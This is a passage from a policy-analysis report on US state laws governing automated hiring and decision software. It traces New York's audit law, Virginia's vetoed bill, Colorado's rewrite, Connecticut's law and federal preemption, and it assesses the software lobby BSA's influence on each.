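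Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used covered software, so these figures are not rates of compliance among employers that had to comply. Some may have used none, some may have decided that the law did not apply to them, and some may have sent notices by email. The researchers therefore refused to call a missing report a violation, and coined "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer complied. EPIC went further than the study in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), where it wrote of "companies' noncompliance" in New York. But the study does support CDT's catch-22, since a missing document did not show whether an employer was exempt, and the researchers had no legal power to find out.

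It gives less support to the case for audits. Auditors in New York calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software selected 36 of 600 male applicants and 14 of 400 female applicants, the rates would be 6% and 3.5%, and the ratio would be 3.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.58. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them. By the researchers' calculation, the city's fines could reach $547,500 a year at most, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. Local Law 144 did not stop an employer that published a ratio of 0.58 from continuing to use the software.

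The audits may also differ in quality. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues added that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data.

The record of official enforcement is worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law, covering its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. The agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls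 to the city's hotline never reached it. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the agency agreed to most of the recommended changes.

A state attorney general might enforce such a law better than a city consumer agency, and a misrouted hotline is easy to fix. Still, the officials missed nearly all of the 17 problems, which were in documents that anyone could read online. New York's experience supports the critics on definitions and enforcement more than on audits, because it suggests that an audit requirement achieves little if employers decide whether it applies and nobody checks.

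### Virginia's HB 2094

The same disputes came up in Virginia in February 2025. EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked state senators to reject HB 2094 unless they amended it. The two groups wanted tighter definitions, fewer exemptions and a right to sue. Consumer Reports also opposed the bill unless it was amended, but the legislature passed it.

EPIC then complained that the bill covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" consequential decisions. The quotation omits the bill's reference to systems intended to be "a substantial factor" in those decisions. But the omission makes little difference, since the Virginia General Assembly defined a substantial factor through the "principal basis" test. That definition is also ambiguous, because it refers to use of an output without human review "or" meaningful consideration by a human. This could mean that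 any human review exempts the company, however careless, or that the review must involve meaningful consideration.

The employer in the hiring example would have had other ways to avoid HB 2094's requirements. The bill exempted systems that perform "a preparatory task" for an assessment, and the employer could have described its ranking that way. The bill also listed access to employment among its consequential decisions but excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context" from its definition of a consumer. The employer could therefore have argued that none of the 1,000 applicants was a consumer.

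Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which expressly ruled out private lawsuits. The attorney general could give a company 45 days to cure a violation. Penalties were at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was willful.

In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said these flaws would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". That is probably right for hiring but too strong for housing, where a landlord whose software rejected tenants with no human involved would have needed an impact assessment, and in many cases would have had to give reasons and offer an appeal. For most exemptions, the bill would also have made companies prove that they qualified, but they would not have had to prove that their systems fell outside the definition of high-risk.

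Nine days after the letter to Virginia's senators, EPIC testified in favor of Connecticut's 2025 SB 2, even though that bill also ruled out private lawsuits. EPIC praised the bill's notices, explanations and appeals, then asked for many of the same changes. It wanted to drop an exception for any "narrow procedural task", which a company might claim for screening résumés. It also wanted to broaden the definition of "substantial factor", which now meant a factor that "alters the outcome". CDT had recommended Connecticut's definition to Colorado the year before, but EPIC thought the 2025 definition too narrow and wanted to add any factor that "assists" in the decision.

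Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy (2025). In the *Governor's Veto*, he raised the opposite objection to EPIC's, calling the bill "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged the veto because of the bill's possible effects on small businesses.

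BSA was more guarded than the Chamber. The day after the veto, BSA (2025) thanked Youngkin for his "careful consideration" but said that HB 2094 had "focused on the right set of issues" and that other leaders could learn from it. BSA had sent Virginia's legislators specific comments in February. Its statement after the veto did not mention the "principal basis" definition, so it is not evidence that BSA wanted the narrowest test in any of these bills.

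## What BSA won and lost in 2025 and 2026

After Youngkin's veto in Virginia, legislators dropped, delayed or narrowed most of the broad state AI bills. BSA had asked for some of these results, but in Colorado it lost provisions it had recommended for years and got a liability rule it had opposed.

### New York and California

In 2025 the New York State Assembly did not pass the New York AI Act, whose provisions for outside audits BSA had attacked. California's legislature held over AB 1018, which BSA had wanted to narrow, at the end of its session that year. BSA avoided both laws for the time being, but there is no evidence that its objections stopped either bill, and ambitious bills often stall in the second chamber.

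BSA also opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", models rather than biased hiring software. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In *Preemption With Precision* (2026), BSA wrote that the amendments would bring the act closer to California's SB 53, which requires safety assessments, public safety documents and incident reports. By then BSA was offering what the two laws had in common as a possible model for Congress. It had failed to stop the RAISE Act, but it could evidently accept the amended version.

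### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado is the best test of BSA's influence, because BSA commented at almost every stage from the first bill to the law that replaced it.

In its April 2024 letter on SB 205, BSA praised the bill's risk management programs and impact assessments, then asked legislators to delete several other duties. These included a developer's duty to tell the attorney general and its other known customers if it learned its system had discriminated, and a deployer's duty to tell the attorney general. BSA argued that one customer's discriminatory use does not make every other use discriminatory. That is true when the fault is in one customer's settings, but a fault in the training data affects every customer, so all of them need the warning.

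The legislature passed SB 205 that May. BSA partly welcomed it in *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), saying that the bill "rightly focuses on high-risk uses of AI" but did not properly reflect the roles of different businesses. Consumer Reports also backed the law and thought Colorado had "stood firm" against technology lobbyists, but asked legislators to strengthen it. CDT was warier, and had told senators that industry had shaped the Connecticut bill that SB 205 was based on far more than consumer and worker groups had.

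That September, BSA briefed a state task force. Its slides, *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), praised five features of the act that had all appeared in BSA's earlier papers and letters, including impact assessments and risk management programs. BSA wanted clearer definitions, changes to incident reporting, and more thought about how the act's consumer rights fitted with privacy law.

The act was already in trouble for reasons mostly unrelated to BSA. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had promised in an open letter to revise it. Weiser (2025) told legislators in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* that the bill had moved quickly and needed more reflection and feedback.

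### A year of failed amendments

Rodriguez first tried to revise Colorado's AI Act in spring 2025, with SB 25-318. The bill would have removed the duty of developers and deployers to use reasonable care against discrimination, and the duty to notify the attorney general, according to JD Supra's *Colorado Legislature Fails to Amend Recent Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). BSA's Meghan Pensyl thanked Rodriguez for his efforts and suggested further changes, according to Jenkins's *BSA Calls for Consideration of Further Changes to Colorado AI Bill* (2025). She said the amendments would "preserve key obligations". A Senate committee voted the bill down 5–2 on 5 May. Pensyl said it was unfortunate that the session would likely end without "important improvements", according to Mitchell's *BSA Addresses Colorado AI Amendment* (2025).

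Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session that August. *Colorado's AI Act*, in Business Law Today, counted four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. On 25 August, BSA (2025) opposed a pending amendment to one of the bills, SB 4, saying it would extend the rules "beyond AI to many types of technology" and leave companies unsure of their obligations. The Senate gave up on a rewrite and moved the act's start from February to June 2026. BSA welcomed the delay the same day, in *Extension of CO AI Act Can Yield More Workable Law* (2025).

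The delay of Colorado's 2024 AI law was a win for BSA, but BSA can hardly take sole credit for it. Woodruff (2026), in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*, credits the delay to pressure from Polis, Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats.

### The replacement, SB 26-189

In October 2025, Polis appointed an 18-member group to draft a compromise, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Some of its meetings were closed to the public. Business, technology, labor and consumer representatives agreed on a draft in March 2026.

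Meanwhile Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge issued an order blocking enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days later and passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

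Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" AI. The new term means software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings and similar output for decisions about individuals. The bill covers this software when its output materially influences a consequential decision. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give its customers documents on the software's intended uses, training data and known limits. A deployer must tell people that it uses the software and, if a decision goes against them, explain the software's role within 30 days. They can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but the deployer has to provide that reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

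The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. BSA had wanted to drop only the reports. Two of the five features it praised in 2024 are gone, and those two were the core of what it had recommended since 2021.

BSA did not fight hard for impact assessments. In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns*, a statement of 4 May, it said that a better law would require "robust assessments". Two days later it sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a letter, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), which never mentioned them. In the letter, BSA thanked legislators for removing the reports and simplifying developers' disclosures, then asked them to change the liability rules and six definitions. BSA, which had encouraged Colorado in 2024 to follow Connecticut, also feared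 that Colorado would now set a precedent for other states.

### Liability for developers

SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue. It states that courts may hold developers as well as deployers liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and requires courts to divide the fault between them.

Suppose a vendor sells software for ranking job applicants, the software marks down people over fifty, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000. The court finds the vendor 60% at fault for its training data and the employer 40% at fault for never reading the low-ranked applications. The vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000, unless existing law makes each liable for the full amount. The vendor cannot pass its $60,000 on to the employer by contract, because the act voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But if the vendor had sold the software only for scheduling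 interviews, and the employer had used it to reject people, the vendor would owe nothing under the act.

BSA objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for decisions "outside of their control". The final text largely resolves this, because a developer is liable only when the customer uses the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. In the example, the vendor is liable for bias from its own training data, which it did control. BSA's objection applies better when the customer follows the instructions and the bias comes from the customer's own records. A court should then put most of the fault on the customer, but the vendor would still have to defend itself.

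BSA also complained that the bill would disrupt existing contracts, and it will. But that disruption is the clause's main benefit for a small employer that has to accept a large vendor's standard terms.

As an alternative, BSA recommended a duty of care, under which the law would tell each company what precautions to take and hold it liable only if it failed to take them. The idea is respectable and has a long history in negligence law. The 2024 act also included this duty, and in 2025 BSA had thanked Rodriguez for amendments that would have removed it. BSA may have thought then that the remaining duties were enough. But only the attorney general could enforce the duty under the 2024 act, so returning to that model would have suited BSA, which opposes private lawsuits.

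### The six definitions

BSA called the bill's definitions too broad. The most important is "materially influence", which covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring" or recommending. An employer whose recruiter approves the software's top 50 applicants would be covered, even if the recruiter could have changed the list. A ranking that only breaks ties would probably be covered too, since it changes who gets an interview. That definition is much broader than the "controlling factor" test in Workday's template or the "principal basis" test in the Virginia bill.

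However, BSA's letter did little to show that the scope was excessive. Its examples of harmless AI were software that organizes files, fills in forms for later human review, forecasts supply problems or detects cyberattacks. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) shows that the bill as introduced already excluded cybersecurity, routine clerical tasks and tools that only summarize or organize information for a person. Supply forecasts would rarely involve a decision about an individual.

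The act partly meets two of BSA's older requests. It exempts routine scheduling, which BSA had raised in California. It also covers price differences only if they are likely to seriously limit a person's access to something such as a loan, whereas the 2024 bill covered "cost" without that condition. Makers of general-purpose models also gained useful protection. A company is not a developer if its component ends up in a covered product without the company's actual knowledge. A chatbot is exempt if nobody markets it or sets it up for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

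BSA got none of the further changes it asked for in the letter of 6 May. The liability section and all six definitions are the same in the final act as in the Colorado Senate text of that date. BSA had also asked in 2024 for a law that needed no broad rulemaking, but the new law requires the attorney general to write rules by the day it takes effect.

### How consumer groups took it

Consumer and labor groups disagreed about the result. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of such groups, called the bill "a good first step" and welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable". BSA had most wanted to remove that provision. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue.

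EPIC was more critical. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it listed the safety and testing requirements that had been lost and objected to the exemptions for many industries. For example, insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant, and most healthcare providers are exempt from the main duties except when hiring. EPIC wrote that individuals cannot hold companies "accountable in court". That is correct for the duties to give notice and reconsider decisions, which only the attorney general can enforce, but EPIC did not mention that the act expressly allows discrimination suits.

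The doubts about official enforcement look justified. Witnesses told a Senate committee that the attorney general's office lacked the resources to enforce the law alone. The legislature then gave the office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time. That employee must help write the rules and, from January, police every covered employer, landlord and lender in the state.

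Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The working group's draft had allowed up to 90 days, which Rodriguez compared to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026).

### Connecticut

The outcome in Connecticut was similar, though the process differed. In 2025 the state Senate scaled back Maroney's SB 2 before passing it, and the House never voted on it. Governor Ned Lamont had opposed the bill.

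The law that Lamont signed in May 2026 combines narrower measures on chatbots, social media, synthetic media and hiring. Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the part on employment. A developer that sells software for employment decisions must give employers the information they need to comply, or take over the employers' duties by contract. Employers must tell applicants about the software before it produces an output, including its purpose and the personal data it uses. Employers cannot cite their use of the software as a defense against a discrimination complaint.

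This law covers far fewer decisions than the SB 2 that BSA called "generally workable" in 2024. It separates developers from deployers, as BSA wanted, but the employment rules, as Wiley describes them, include no impact assessments. BSA's fear of a precedent had some basis, because Connecticut's definition of the software follows Colorado's almost phrase for phrase, including "materially influence", although both states may have taken the words from an older text.

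### Preemption in Congress

As states took different approaches to AI regulation, BSA pushed harder for federal preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1. EPIC noted that 40 attorneys general, hundreds of legislators and hundreds of public interest groups had opposed it. Their main objection was that a moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them.

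BSA's January 2026 plan avoids that objection, at least in principle. Craig Albright, its chief US lobbyist, proposed that any national rules Congress sets on a specific AI issue should override state laws "addressing the same issue" and leave other state laws in place. States could still legislate on fraud, consumer protection and the workplace. He argued that a patchwork of laws hurts developers, customers and consumers, and that a narrow approach had a better chance of winning votes from both parties.

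BSA's proposal is moderate compared with two others, because it would override state laws only once a federal one existed. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published that month, asked Congress to suspend certain state laws while it worked out a national framework. According to Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* (2026), the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions for laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud.

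But the plan does not require the federal rule to be as strong as the state rules it displaces. For frontier models, BSA suggested some mandatory duties, along with "voluntary disclosure expectations" that would shield companies that met them from binding state transparency requirements. The phrase "same issue" can also be read narrowly or broadly. A federal law on frontier safety would leave Colorado's hiring rules in place, but a federal law on consequential decisions could displace them.

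BSA welcomed a House draft in June 2026 but was still asking senators for a national standard in July. By then, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement suggesting that existing federal law may preempt even SB 26-189, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). If that view prevails, Coloradans could lose that law's reduced protections without Congress voting on a replacement.

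### Who deserves the credit

The table sets BSA's main requests beside what happened.

| What BSA asked for | Outcome | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|
| No New York AI Act | Did not pass in 2025 | Many bills stall in the second chamber |
| No RAISE Act | Became law, with amendments | The governor's terms; California's law as a ready model |
| A narrower AB 1018 | Held over from 2025 | Many bills stall in the second chamber |
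| No reports of discrimination to Colorado's attorney general | Granted in 2026 | Polis, the state Chamber of Commerce, the xAI lawsuit, federal pressure |
| Impact assessments and risk management programs in Colorado | Lost in 2026 | The same pressures, which favored fewer duties of every kind |
| No new liability rules for developers in Colorado | Refused | A bargain that labor and consumer groups had helped make |
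| A national standard that overrides state laws | Not in place by July 2026 | State opposition; disagreement over how far to go |

Rodriguez told the Senate committee that "massive amounts of money" had gone into fighting his 2024 act. He blamed technology companies but did not single out BSA. He also said the new bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to go "a different direction" on AI. The act would probably have been weakened even without BSA, given the many lobbyists, the lawsuit and the reluctant governor.

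BSA's influence is easier to judge in cases where it wanted something that other business groups did not. The president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, many of whose members buy software, had helped negotiate the compromise and testified for it. The Colorado Technology Association called the result "a more balanced path forward". BSA, which mainly represents sellers, wrote to legislators asking them to reopen the part that divided liability between sellers and buyers. The Senate passed the bill 34–1 the next day with that part intact.
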